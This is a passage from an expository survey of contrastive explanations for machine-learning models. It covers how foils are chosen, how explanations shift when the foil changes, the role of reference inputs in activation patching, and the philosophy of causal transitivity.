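Grammar covers only some of the choices a model makes. When Yin and Neubig needed pairs of easily confused words for a study with human participants, they took ten from BLiMP and found another ten statistically. Wherever a given word occurred in a collection of Wikipedia text, they recorded the probability the model gave to other words, and they kept the pairs with the highest confusion scores. This method gives foils that compete with the fact across many sentences, but not necessarily in the sentence a user is asking about.

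### The correct answer as foil to an error

When a model makes a mistake, its developer usually wants to know why it didn't give the right answer, so that answer is the natural foil. Ross and colleagues give an example from reading comprehension. In the passage, Mark goes up in his friend George's small plane and, after landing, thanks him for "those two trips", explaining that it was his first and his last. The model answered that Mark had gone up twice, but the correct answer was "only once". With "only once" as the foil, their program changed the joke to mention a single flight, and the model then answered correctly. This suggests that the model had taken the joke literally.

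This rule requires someone to know the correct answer, so it suits debugging better than everyday use, where people often consult a model because they don't know it. The rule is also harder to apply to long outputs. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem may contain hundreds of tokens, and somebody has to decide which one was the mistake and which token should have replaced it. Several tokens may qualify, or none. Tan and colleagues required the replacement to put the output back on a correct course, and they found usable pairs in only 17.0% to 40.7% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

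### The average over all outputs

An explanation of the log-probability needs no named foil because it averages over every other output, weighted by probability. However, it has the same problem with variants as using the runner-up as the foil. In the storm example, the outputs other than "grey" have a combined probability of 0.60, so "gray" gets 42% of the weight and "dark" 25%, while "white" gets about 3%. The explanation would be mostly about spelling and style. An unweighted average would consist almost entirely of comparisons with words that nobody would have considered.

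### Predicting what the person would have chosen

Buçinca and colleagues wanted the foil to reflect the user's thinking without making the user state it. They built a program that recommends exercise for fictional people. One component picks the recommendation, which is the fact. Another, trained on earlier human decisions, predicts what an average person would recommend, which is the foil. A third component finds how the two differ, and a language model describes the differences in prose.

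One fictional person, Natalie, was a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, and who enjoyed indoor group activities. The program recommended pilates and predicted that many people would choose resistance training. According to its explanation, resistance training might build muscle better, but pilates would do more for her flexibility. An ordinary explanation of the same recommendation also covered the intensity of the exercise and Natalie's preference for indoor group activities.

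The prediction is for an average person, so it can be wrong about a particular reader. Someone thinking of swimming would still be told about resistance training. In the experiment, people learned somewhat more with predicted foils than with random ones, but the difference was only marginally significant.

The rule also needs a suitable task. Participants chose from a menu of seven exercises, which the program described by intensity, benefits and usual setting, so any two were easy to compare. Predicting which word a reader would have expected next in an essay would be much harder, and there is usually no record of past human decisions to learn from.

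### Letting a search find the foil

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that looks for something absent from the input whose presence would have changed the classification, rather than choosing a foil in advance. The paper calls this a pertinent negative, a term from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever might have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of chills and sputum points to flu. The method also finds pertinent positives, the smallest parts of the input that are enough on their own to produce the same classification.

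Let x be the input, t the class that the network gave it, and δ a set of additions to x. For an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, δ can make pixels brighter but not darker. The method searches for the δ that minimises

c · f(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

where

f(δ) = max{ S(t) − [max over i ≠ t of S(i)], −κ }

and S(i) is the network's score for class i on the altered input x + δ. The four terms do different jobs:

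- **Changing the class.** f(δ) is the original class's lead over its strongest competitor. It falls as the competitor catches up and continues to fall until the competitor is ahead by κ. Beyond that point there is no further reward. The constant c sets how much this term matters relative to the others.
- **Changing few pixels.** ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute sizes of the changes. In practice, each step of the search moves every change towards zero by β and sets it to exactly zero if it is smaller than β. Most pixels therefore stay as they were.
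- **Avoiding large changes.** ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of the squared changes, so one large change costs more than several small ones with the same total.
- **Keeping the result realistic.** AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and then reconstruct them. One trained on digits reconstructs digits well and other images badly. The last term is the reconstruction error, so it penalises additions that make the image look unlike a digit.

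Without the last term, scattered faint pixels might be enough to change the class. Such a change would resemble an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to fool a network, and a reader would learn little from it. Dhurandhar and colleagues found that their explanations were often convincing without the autoencoder but clearer with it. For example, the horizontal line that would turn a 4 into a 9 became much more pronounced. They left the autoencoder out for two other datasets, because one had too few examples to train it and almost any combination of features was realistic in the other.

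The search starts from δ = 0 and takes 1,000 steps. It then adjusts c and starts again, nine times in all. Whenever no addition has changed the class, it multiplies c by ten. The program keeps the addition with the smallest combined size among those that changed the class.

This objective does not specify a foil. The expression "max over i ≠ t" means whichever other class has the highest score at that moment. The search first moves towards the runner-up, but if the additions raise a third class's score above the runner-up's, it moves towards that class instead. One of the images was a 3, and the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have made it a 5. Even if 8 had been the runner-up, the search could have ended at 5, because closing both loops of an 8 might have taken more ink. The foil is therefore the class that the search could reach with the smallest additions,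 and the user learns which class it is only after the search ends.

The effect is easiest to see in a set of invoices that a company had classified as low, medium or high risk. A medium-risk invoice could have moved to either low or high risk. The search found that high risk was closer, and its explanation was that the vendor was not on any list of forbidden parties. An expert agreed that the company would have blocked the invoice if the vendor had been on such a list. But this explanation would not have helped an accountant who wanted to know why the invoice was not low risk.

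Experts judged whether each pertinent negative made sense as a reason for the classification, and found the pertinent negatives suitable for 94.7% of the 45 invoices they examined. Nobody asked them which alternative they had in mind. Dhurandhar and colleagues also report that adding the pertinent negative changed the class in every case on all three datasets, which is unsurprising because the program keeps only additions that change the class.

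The limits on δ also restrict which foils the search can find. Adding strokes can turn a 3 into an 8, but probably can't turn an 8 into a 3, because that requires erasing something. A user who asks why a digit is an 8 rather than a 3 may therefore be asking about a foil that the search can't find.

### Searching for an input that gives a named foil

MiCE and CDeepEx also search for changes to the input, but the user names the target class. In the terms used earlier, both produce counterfactual explanations, although Ross and colleagues call MiCE's explanations contrastive.

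MiCE edits text with a language model, called the editor, trained to fill gaps in a text given its label. For a new text, MiCE blanks out the words to which the classifier's score is most sensitive, puts the foil's label in front, and has the editor fill the gaps in 15 ways. It varies the share of words blanked out from 0% to 55% to find a small share that still changes the classification to the foil. If no version does, MiCE continues from the three most promising versions, for up to three rounds.

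MiCE trained its editor using the classifier's own predictions as labels. Its edits changed the classifier's prediction to the foil for all of the film reviews, 99.2% of the newsgroup posts and 91.5% of the reading-comprehension questions, and changed between 17% and 33% of the words on average. Giving the editor labels made its edits much smaller. On film reviews, the average edit covered 17% of the words when the editor had labels during both training and editing, and 37% when it had them at neither stage.

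Even when the foil is named, many explanations are possible. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE with people who rewrote 76 film reviews to reverse their sentiment. MiCE's edits were similar in size to theirs, but on average it changed only about 30% of the words the people had changed. The people were trying to reverse the meaning of each review, while MiCE only had to change the classifier's prediction. It sometimes did this by replacing a rating of 7/10 with 4/10 and leaving the praise in place, which showed that the classifier relied heavily on numerical scores.

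CDeepEx works on images. It relies on a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers, z, into a realistic image. The program first finds the list z₀ that best reproduces the image in question, and adds back whatever detail the generator missed. It then looks for the z closest to z₀ that satisfies three conditions, where L is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to a class:

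- L(fact) = L(foil)
- L(fact) − L(k) ≥ ε for every other class k
- L(foil) − L(k) ≥ ε for every other class k

The explanation is the difference between the original image and the new one. Under the first condition, the fact and foil have equal logits, so the search stops where the classifier rates them equally likely. The generator keeps the altered image realistic, much as the autoencoder does in the search for pertinent negatives.

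The conditions on other classes keep the search on the user's question. An earlier method, xGEMs, lacked them. When Feghahati and colleagues ran their own version of xGEMs on digits, fact and foil became equally likely, but a third class was typically more likely than either, and traces of that digit appeared in the explanation. In a test on photographs of faces, the classes were blonde women, dark-haired women and dark-haired men. When the question was about a woman's hair colour, xGEMs altered the whole structure of the face, which moved the image towards the male class.

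CDeepEx pointed to the eyes instead, and Feghahati and colleagues concluded that the classifier had learned eye colour rather than hair colour. They checked this by lightening the eyes in a photograph of a dark-haired woman, whereas xGEMs had suggested darkening them. The probability of "blonde" rose, as CDeepEx's explanation implied, but in the plotted results it stayed below 10%, while "dark-haired" stayed above 90%. Eye colour evidently had some influence on the classifier, but this example doesn't show that it determined the classification.

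A generator could in principle determine how a class looks in an explanation, regardless of what the classifier has learned. To test this, Feghahati and colleagues trained a digit classifier without any 8s and then gradually introduced them, keeping the generator fixed. The explanations of "why not 8?" looked increasingly like an 8 as the classifier improved, so they at least partly reflected what it had learned.

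### How people infer a foil that nobody stated

Most of the social scientists Miller surveyed hold that every "why" question has a foil and that listeners are good at inferring it when it is unstated. Miller adds that no particular foil is certain to be the right one, and Jacovi and Goldberg likewise call the choice of a foil for a classifier "non-trivial".

Earlier research mostly classified the possible foils or showed that context affects them. Denis Hilton, for example, distinguished contrasts between objects, between times, and between what happened and what is normal. Seth Chin-Parker and Alexandra Bradner found that people gave different kinds of explanation when the background information changed. Neither gives a listener a way to pick the foil in a particular case.

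Besch and Gerstenberg tested three possible cues in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (2026). They wrote five short scenarios with three versions each. In one version, only Frank wants cooler air, it is hotter outside than inside, and air conditioning would work better than opening a window. Then Sally opens the window, and someone asks why. The person might be asking why Sally opened it rather than Frank, why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, or why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning.

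The 200 participants were divided among four groups, and each saw all 15 versions. One group chose what the questioner meant. The other groups did not see the "why" question and chose from the same alternatives in answer to one of these:

- What could happen next? (asked before they knew what Sally did)
- Which alternative is closest to what happened?
- What could have happened instead?

Besch and Gerstenberg then checked how well each of the other groups' choices predicted the foils chosen by the first group. Answers to "What could have happened instead?" accounted for 67% of the variation, compared with 37% for judgments of closeness and 33% for predictions, made beforehand, of what could happen next. An analysis of the individual choices gave the same ranking, but there the predictions did worse than random guessing.

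Besch and Gerstenberg attribute this to what a listener learns from the event. Before Sally acts, Frank seems the most likely person to do something, because he feels hot. Once she has opened the window, she too seems to have wanted to cool the room or to help Frank, and the listener wonders why she didn't use the air conditioning.

The wording may have influenced the result, because "what could have happened instead?" is close to asking for the foil directly. Participants also picked from three alternatives that the researchers had written, which is easier than thinking of one. The experiment shows which foil people attribute to an imaginary questioner who knows what they know, but not how often they would correctly identify a real questioner's foil.

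Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models, 50 times for each version. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice matched the human participants' in 12 of the 15 versions, and GPT-5.2's matched in 10. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, matched in 6 and 5, when random guessing would match in about 5. The models' answers about what could have happened instead also poorly predicted which foils they chose. The researchers recommend that people state the foil when they ask chatbots "why" questions.

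These findings are indirect evidence against the automatic rules. The runner-up is the output the model nearly produced, whereas people ask "why" when an output differs from what they expected. A search for the smallest change relies on a kind of closeness, but closeness was a much weaker guide to the foil than what people thought could have happened instead. This comparison is loose, because the closeness of two events in a story is not the same as distance in pixels or words.

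A more basic difficulty is that the runner-up, the average and the search for pertinent negatives use only the model and the input, so they give everyone the same foil. Two people can look at the same output and wonder about different alternatives, as the peasant and the official did about the famine in India. Any rule that ignores who is asking must give at least one of them the wrong foil. Predicting the person's choice could avoid this if it made a separate prediction for each person, but the version that Buçinca and colleagues tested made one prediction for everybody.

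Asking the user is the dependable way to learn the foil, but participants in the exercise experiment felt less competent and less autonomous when they had to commit to a choice first. A program could instead offer a few alternatives and let the user pick one, much as Besch and Gerstenberg did with their participants. It would still need an automatic rule to draw up the list, but the list would only have to include the right foil.

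## How far the explanation depends on the foil

For many of the methods described so far, simple algebra gives the exact effect of changing the foil. Suppose a method gives every output a its own list of scores, S(a), with one score for each input word, and explains fact t against foil f by subtraction:

E(t, f) = S(t) − S(f)

Replacing foil f with foil g then changes the explanation by

E(t, g) − E(t, f) = [S(t) − S(g)] − [S(t) − S(f)] = S(f) − S(g) = E(f, g)

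When the foil is switched, the change in the explanation is itself a contrastive explanation, with the old foil as the fact and the new foil as the foil. In the three-word table of scores for "barking", switching from "crying" to "walking" changes the explanation from (0.2, 1.8, 0) to (1.5, 0.2, 0), where the numbers are for "stop", "dog" and "from", in that order. The difference is (1.3, −1.6, 0). Subtracting the "walking" row from the "crying" row gives the same result: 0.8 − (−0.5) = 1.3 for "stop", 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.6 for "dog", and 3.0 − 3.0 = 0 for "from".

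This calculation does not depend on the fact, so switching the foil from "crying" to "walking" would have changed the explanation by the same amounts if the model had produced "growling" instead. Two foils can also be about equally probable and still give very different explanations. In this example, the logits of "crying" and "walking" are 4.0 and 4.3, a difference of only 0.3, because the changes of 1.3 and −1.6 nearly cancel. A program that treats foils as interchangeable because their probabilities are close may therefore report a different word as the most important one, depending on which foil it uses.

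The identity holds for the raw scores of gradient × input, erasure, LRP and ALTI-Logit, all of which allow this subtraction. It no longer holds for heat maps that rescale each explanation by its own largest score, as those of Tan and colleagues do.

The identity fails for the gradient norm, which discards signs. Suppose a word's embedding is a single number, and the slopes of the fact and the two foils with respect to it are 3, 1 and 5. The contrastive gradient norm is |3 − 1| = 2 for the first foil and |3 − 5| = 2 for the second, even though raising the number would favour the fact over the first foil and the second foil over the fact. These norms differ by 0, but the norm for one foil against the other is |1 − 5| = 4. By the triangle inequality, changing the foil can change the gradient norm by at most the norm for one foil against the other. Foils that respond to a word in the same way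 therefore give it similar norms, but foils that respond differently can do so too.

Jacovi and colleagues' δ measures how an intervention changes the fact's share of the probability. It also violates the identity, because shares are not linear in the logits. In the three-word example, removing "dog" gives a δ of 0.33 with "crying" as the foil and 0.03 with "walking". Under the identity, the δ for "crying" against "walking" would equal the difference, −0.30, but it is −0.36.

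The difference between two minimal edits has no meaning. For example, replacing "dog" with "baby" might change the model's prediction from "barking" to "crying", and replacing "stop" with "excuse" might change it from "barking" to "walking". An edit that changed "crying" to "walking" would also have to start from a different sentence, one that the model completes with "crying". Because the search returns only the smallest edit, a slight difference between two foils can determine which of two nearly tied edits a user sees.

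### New questions and unstable answers

Changing the foil usually changes the question, so a large change in the explanation is not necessarily a fault. It is a problem when the two foils mean the same thing to the person asking.

Suppose the sentence about storm clouds over the harbour ends in "white", and a reader asks why the model did not choose grey. The program must use either "grey" or "gray" as the foil. By the identity, the two explanations differ by the explanation of one spelling against the other, so "harbour" counts more heavily against "white" when the foil is the British "grey". Both explanations may be faithful to the model, but the answer to the reader's question depends on a choice of spelling that nobody considered.

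Errors in the method can also make the explanation change with the foil. If a method misjudges how much "storm" contributed to "gray" but not to "grey", switching the foil from one to the other will change the explanation even if the model treats them alike. Comparing the explanations can't distinguish this error from a real difference within the model. To tell them apart, one has to intervene on the model, for instance by removing "storm" and measuring how both logits change. The explanations also can't settle whether two foils amount to the same question, because that depends on the reader.

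### Foils that draw on the same evidence

Yin and Neubig looked for groups of foils that GPT-2 distinguishes from a given fact using similar evidence. They took the ten most frequent words in each major part of speech as facts and the 10,000 most frequent vocabulary items as foils. For each fact, they drew 500 sentences at random from a collection of Wikipedia text and computed a contrastive explanation for every foil in every sentence, using only the two gradient methods. They then joined each foil's 500 explanations into one list of numbers and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group foils whose lists were close together.

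Many of the groups matched distinctions that linguists draw. With "he" as the fact, one group contained "she", "her", "herself", "hers" and their capitalised forms. With "page", one group was largely plural nouns such as "tabs", "icons" and "doors". "Black" had one group of colours and another of words such as "Asian", "Italian" and "American". "Girl" had four groups, which were other words for people, men's names, women's names, and objects such as "window". The input words that mattered also differed between groups. Names such as "Veronica" helped GPT-2 predict "girl" rather than a man's name, while words for human actions, such as "invented", helped it predict "girl" rather than an object.

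Yin and Neubig checked whether the groups merely reflected general similarity between words by looking up the nearest neighbours of some foils in GPT-2's word embeddings. The neighbours of "she" included "he", "they" and "we", so closeness in the embeddings did not separate the pronouns by gender as the explanations did.

When the fact was a gendered pronoun, Yin and Neubig did not find the expected group of foils that differ from it in number, such as "they". They suggest that GPT-2 often resolves number when it distinguishes a pronoun from a name, or male from female. Other groups look like collections of common words. One group for "back" and one for "five" both begin "the, to, a, in, and, on". The paper presents the groups through examples, so it is hard to tell how typical the coherent ones are.

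The identity also affects what the groups mean. With gradient × input, every foil's explanation is S(t) − S(f), so changing the fact would move every point in the clustering by the same amount and leave the distances between them unchanged. Unless one rescales the scores first, the fact can affect the groups only through the choice of sentences. The group of female pronouns found for "he" would then reflect how GPT-2 scores those pronouns in such sentences, and the same group should appear for any other fact tested on the same sentences. With the gradient norm, the fact does affect the distances.

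If the groups are real, a user doesn't have to name exactly the right foil. A user who asks why the model wrote "he" rather than a female pronoun should get a broadly similar explanation whether the foil is "she" or "her". But each clustering is based on 500 sentences, so two foils that are close overall may still produce different explanations for the one sentence the user is asking about.

### When the average hides the strongest foil

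If foils fall into groups that depend on different evidence, an average over all of them can hide a group for which the result is reversed. Liu, Ye and colleagues tested for this in *Beyond Mean Foils* (2026), using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Their explanation method divides an image into eight regions and selects the one whose removal most reduces the correct label's score. They kept only the images in which this region looked like a good explanation, meaning that at least half of it lay within the box around the object and that removing it lowered the correct label's score by more than it lowered the average score of the other labels.

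They then compared the correct label with the other label whose score fell the most when the region was removed. In 41.08% to 64.78% of these images, depending on the dataset and the version of CLIP, that label's score fell by more than the correct label's. With that label as the foil, the highlighted region is evidence for the foil, but an explanation that averaged over foils would have presented it as a reason for the correct label.

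Parts of other objects in the region account for little of the effect. When Liu and colleagues excluded every label that annotators had marked as present in the image, 39.69% to 63.64% of the explanations still failed. The failures were often large on COCO, the larger dataset, where more than 35% of the explanations failed by over 0.5 on the logit scale. On the smaller VOC dataset, the figure was below 14%. Picking another region usually would not have helped, because for about 93% of the failures on COCO and 70% on VOC, none of the eight regions favoured the correct label over every other.

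These are worst-case rates. COCO may have had more failures partly because it has 79 other labels and VOC has only 19, and the largest of 79 reductions is more likely to exceed the correct label's than the largest of 19. The foil that reverses an explanation may also be one that nobody would ask about. Liu and colleagues show that a favourable average does not guarantee that an explanation will hold for the particular foil a user has in mind, but not how often real users' foils would reverse it.

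### Foils for real mistakes

Tan and colleagues studied language model errors on four benchmarks without prepared foils. IFEval tests instruction following, MATH tests mathematics, and EvalPlus tests programming. In GAIA2, the model acts as an assistant that uses software tools. GAIA2 inputs averaged 12,374 tokens, while the averages for the other three benchmarks were between 54 and 169. The errors came from Qwen3-4B on GAIA2 and from Qwen3-0.6B on the others.

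The fact was the first token at which the output went wrong. Four other language models (GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking) each proposed a token, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. On the three benchmarks for which Tan and colleagues give figures, at least two models proposed exactly the same token in 56.0% to 74.3% of cases. Counting proposals up to three tokens apart as agreement raised the range to 86.7–89.2%. That tolerance is generous for this purpose, because an explanation concerns one position in the text, and a proposal three tokens later would have a different fact and foil and a longer prefix.

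They searched the model's ten most probable tokens at that position and chose as the foil the highest-ranked one that would correct the output. If none would, they searched the ten most probable tokens of a larger model from the same family, and if that failed too, they chose a token by hand. The table shows how many mistakes gave a usable pair and why the others did not.

| | IFEval | GAIA2 | MATH | EvalPlus |
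|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes collected | 265 | 300 | 91 | 270 |
| Usable pairs | 20.8% | 17.0% | 40.7% | 19.6% |
| Output never ended | 17.3% | 12% | 6.7% | 0% |
| No identifiable first error | 0% | 5% | 6.7% | 43.3% |
| No valid foil | 67.3% | 68% | 37.7% | 36.8% |
| Logit difference too small | 1.9% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |

The main obstacle on IFEval and GAIA2 was finding a foil. In about two-thirds of the mistakes, no single token would have corrected the output, so the method had no right token to contrast with the one the model produced. The exact figures deserve some caution because the IFEval column adds up to 107.3%. The 67.3% figure also matches no whole number of cases out of 265, but it does match 35 out of 52, so the reasons for exclusion on IFEval probably come from a smaller sample than the 265 mistakes.

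The percentages of usable pairs correspond to 55, 51, 37 and 53 cases, or 196 in total. But an appendix analysis covers only 57 cases, described there as all the usable ones: 21 from IFEval, 17 from MATH, 19 from EvalPlus and none from GAIA2. The paper does not explain the difference, and its other results are based on still other numbers of cases.

Two annotators sorted the usable cases by whether the explanation showed why the model had preferred the wrong token. They could see the reason in the heat map of the input in some cases, only in an attribution graph, which traces the scores through the model's layers, in others, and in neither for the rest. The heat map was enough in most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, and in 34 of the appendix's 57 cases. The most common reason they found was that the model had given too little weight to a relevant word, such as "commas" in the request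 for a Shakespearean itinerary. Sometimes the model had given too much weight to an irrelevant one. For example, when Qwen3-0.6B had to write a Python function that accepted two numbers in either order, it began a range with "(a" where it needed "(min", and an earlier "(a" in the prompt had a high score.

A substantial share of the mathematics errors remained unexplained even with the graphs. In one case, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, and it then preferred "0" to "1" as the next digit. The true value is about 1.415, so the fact and foil were clear, but the mistake lay in the calculation and no word in the prompt accounts for it. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining it would require tracing the calculation through individual neurons.

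The sorting depended a good deal on who did it. Before the annotators discussed their criteria, they agreed on the outcome for 71.4% of 21 IFEval cases, 50.0% of 16 MATH cases and 47.4% of 19 EvalPlus cases. They agreed on the type of fault (too little weight, too much or both) for 38.9% of 18 IFEval cases, 40.0% of 5 MATH cases and 58.3% of 12 EvalPlus cases. After the discussion, they agreed on the outcome for 88.2% of 34 cases and on the type of fault for 83.3% of 24. All of these later cases came from EvalPlus, so there are no post-discussion figures for mathematics, where the claim that errors remain unexplained matters most.

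Tan and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted words influenced the mistake. In 60 randomly chosen cases from all four benchmarks, they masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 2.0 with CP-LRP, an older variant, and both methods worked in every case. With ordinary gradients, it took 3.7 tokens and worked in 96.7% of cases. The tokens that LRP ranked highest evidently mattered. But masking counted as a success whenever any other token took first place, so the results are only weak evidence about whether the scores explain the choice between the wrong token and the foil. Tan and colleagues don't report how many tokens it would have taken if they had masked them at random.

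Tan and colleagues kept the pair fixed and explained the same contrast in other models. On the IFEval cases, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B mostly preferred the foil to the wrong token, and the instruction in the prompt clearly counted against the wrong token, which it had not done in the smallest model. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that the larger models improved for the right reason. Part of the shift is arithmetical, however, because the scores roughly add up to the logit difference, so many of them have to become negative when a model reverses its preference. Scores for the rest of the prompt and for the answer so far also became more negative.

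### What twelve cases can show

Tan and colleagues tested whether the choice of foil mattered. They took 12 cases at random, gave each three more foils, and compared the ten tokens that contributed most to the wrong output. On average, 7.51 of the ten were the same as with the original foil. They conclude that their qualitative findings are stable across plausible foils.

This kind of overlap is a weak measure of stability because it ignores order. In the barking example, the two words with positive scores are "stop" and "dog" whether the foil is "crying" or "walking". The overlap is complete, but the most important word changes from "dog" to "stop". The comparison also covered only the tokens that favoured the wrong output. The word "commas" should have counted against the comma, so it would have been missing from the list even if the model had used it correctly.

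Some overlap is also inevitable. An IFEval prompt has 54 tokens on average, and if half of them had positive scores, two random selections of ten from that half would share 3.7 tokens on average. By the identity, all four explanations of a case also start from the same scores for the fact, S(t), and differ only in what they subtract. If the fact's scores are large, they will dominate every list, whatever the foil.

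Twelve cases are also too few to rule out occasional large changes. If the foil completely altered the explanation in one mistake out of ten, a random sample of 12 would include no such mistake 28% of the time. The sample could not include the many mistakes that had no valid foil, and the further foils were all plausible continuations of the same text. The result is therefore some evidence that similar foils lead to similar explanations of mistakes, as Yin and Neubig's groups of foils would suggest. It doesn't show how much the explanation would change if the foil changed the question being asked.

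### The reference input matters as well

Researchers have examined a similar problem more thoroughly for the reference input, the altered input with which a method compares the real one. Most of the evidence comes from activation patching, a method for finding which of a model's internal components produce an output. Researchers first run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its internal values. They then run it on an altered prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". In a third run, they repeat the altered prompt but replace one component's values with those from the clean run. If this brings back the answer "Paris", the component evidently carries information that the answer depends on.

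In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared replacing the key words in the prompt with similar ones, as above, to adding large random numbers (noise) to their embeddings. Earlier researchers, using noise, had concluded that GPT-2 XL retrieves such facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda also found that the measured effect peaked in those layers when they used noise, but the peak largely disappeared when they replaced words instead. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. For some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacement gave the sharper result.

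Zhang and Nanda also examined sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". Earlier work had identified which attention heads, the units that make up an attention block, were responsible. Noise and replacement picked out different heads, even when the same words were altered and success was measured the same way. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal operation because nothing in its training resembled such inputs. Certain heads normally put an average of 58% of their attention on "Mary". With replacement, their attention switched to the other name, but with noise it was split, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other.

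The difference between noise and replacement is a kind of instability, because both methods were supposed to answer the same question. Changing which words to alter is more like changing the foil. When Zhang and Nanda altered the second "John", they missed most of the heads that copy the name into the answer. When they altered the first "John" and "Mary", nearly every version of the method found all three of these heads. They suggest that the two alterations trace different information. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, argues more generally that the altered prompt in effect defines the task. Its experiments swap either the letter of the correct option or its content, which separates choosing an answer from naming it.

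The reference input can also determine the foil. Zhang and Nanda measured success partly by the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", and they used "Rome" because it was the right answer for the Colosseum, the landmark in their reference prompt. A different landmark would have changed the foil as well as the reference input. Random noise has no corresponding answer, so when they used it as the reference, they had to take the foil from the Colosseum prompt.

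The results also depended on the measure of success. With replaced words, patching at the last token of the subject had 4.33 times the total effect of patching at its middle tokens when measured by the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 times when measured by the logit difference. Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. If the altered prompt has already reduced that answer's probability to 0.03, restoring such a component can lower it by at most 0.03. In one test, where the probability had fallen to 0.0005, this measure missed both of the heads known to have this effect, but the logit difference still detected them.

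Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the dependence on the reference input into the definition of a component's importance. They patch in the opposite direction, putting a value from the altered run into the clean one. Let Y(x, m) be the model's result, such as a logit difference, on input x when the component has the value m, and let M(x) be the value it normally has on x. With reference input x′, its importance is

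Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

If we replace x′ with another reference input x″, the last term cancels and the importance changes by

Y(x, M(x″)) − Y(x, M(x′))

This resembles the identity for foils but is less convenient, because each new reference input requires more runs, whereas a single run gives the logits of every possible foil. The cancellation fails when one patches clean values into the altered run, as Zhang and Nanda did, because changing the reference then also changes the input to the whole model.

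Researchers usually average such scores over many prompts and keep the most important components, which they call a circuit. Méloux and colleagues varied the prompts, the strength of the noise and several procedural settings in GPT-2 and two small Llama models, and found that small changes could produce very different circuits. The choice of reference was one cause, but resampling the prompts from the same dataset also changed the circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a revised scoring method was at least as stable under resampling as the usual one, but that sentences built on different templates still activated distinct circuits.

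The choice of reference input does not always matter so much. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared several ways of altering the input to a protein language model while looking for the components that detect repeated sequences. All of the alterations recovered a shared core of components, though some also produced larger circuits. Circuits found with one kind of alteration worked about as well when tested with another. The reference input therefore affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it revealed.

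Heimersheim and Nanda, in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), advise researchers to try a range of altered prompts, since each gives different information. The benchmark for circuit-finding methods described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) instead supplies one fixed altered input for every prompt, so that scores are comparable across methods. However, a method's rank could change with a different set of altered inputs.

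## When a chain of contrastive explanations is valid

Suppose one explanation shows that a word in the prompt made a model write a certain line, and another shows that the line made it give a certain answer. Concluding that the word explains the answer assumes that causation is transitive, meaning that if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e. Philosophers have found cases in which both links of a chain hold but the conclusion is false, even though, as Broadbent (2010) notes in *Causes of causes*, causal relations appear to add up in the way that transitive relations do.

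### The dog bite and the boulder

The philosopher Michael McDermott devised a well-known counterexample. A right-handed terrorist has to press a detonator at noon. Just before noon, a dog bites his right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to press with his left hand, and pressing with his left hand caused the explosion. Yet the bite doesn't seem to have caused the explosion, because without the bite he would have used his right hand.

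Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, turns the case into equations. Let D be 1 if the dog bites and 0 if it doesn't. Let P be 0 if the terrorist doesn't press the button, 1 if he presses it with his right hand and 2 if he presses it with his left. Let E be 1 if the bomb explodes. Then

P = 1 + D

E = min(P, 1)

The bite changes P from 1 to 2. P changes E only by moving between 0 and one of the other values, so E is 1 whether or not the dog bites. Hitchcock calls this a failure of composition because D affects P and P can affect E, but combining the two equations gives a constant.

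In another of his examples, which he takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to survive, but the boulder did not save his life. If F is 1 when the boulder falls, D is 1 when the hiker ducks and S is 1 when he survives, the equations are

D = F

S = max(1 − F, D)

F appears in the equations for both S and D. The boulder affects the hiker's survival by two routes, endangering him and warning him, and the two effects cancel. The dog bite affects the explosion by only one route.

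David Lewis kept transitivity mainly to handle cases where a backup would have produced the same effect. Suppose a trainee assassin shoots a victim, and a supervisor would have fired if the trainee had lost his nerve. The death doesn't depend on the trainee's shot, but the shot clearly caused it. Lewis connected the shot to the death through an intermediate event, the bullet in flight, on which the death does depend. Hitchcock gets the same result without a chain by holding fixed that the supervisor did not fire and asking what would have happened if the trainee had not fired either. The victim would have lived, so the shot was a cause. Hitchcock concludes that philosophers lose nothing by giving up transitivity.

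### Keeping the contrast fixed

In *Contrastive Causation* (2005), the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer tried to keep a version of transitivity. He argued that a full causal claim has four parts and takes the form "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*". Such a claim is true, roughly, if e* would have occurred had c* occurred. He called his rule differential transitivity. Suppose one claim has c as its cause and d as its effect, with the alternatives c* and d*, and a second claim starts from d and d* and ends with e and e*. The rule allows us to drop the middle step and conclude that c rather than c* causes e rather than e*.

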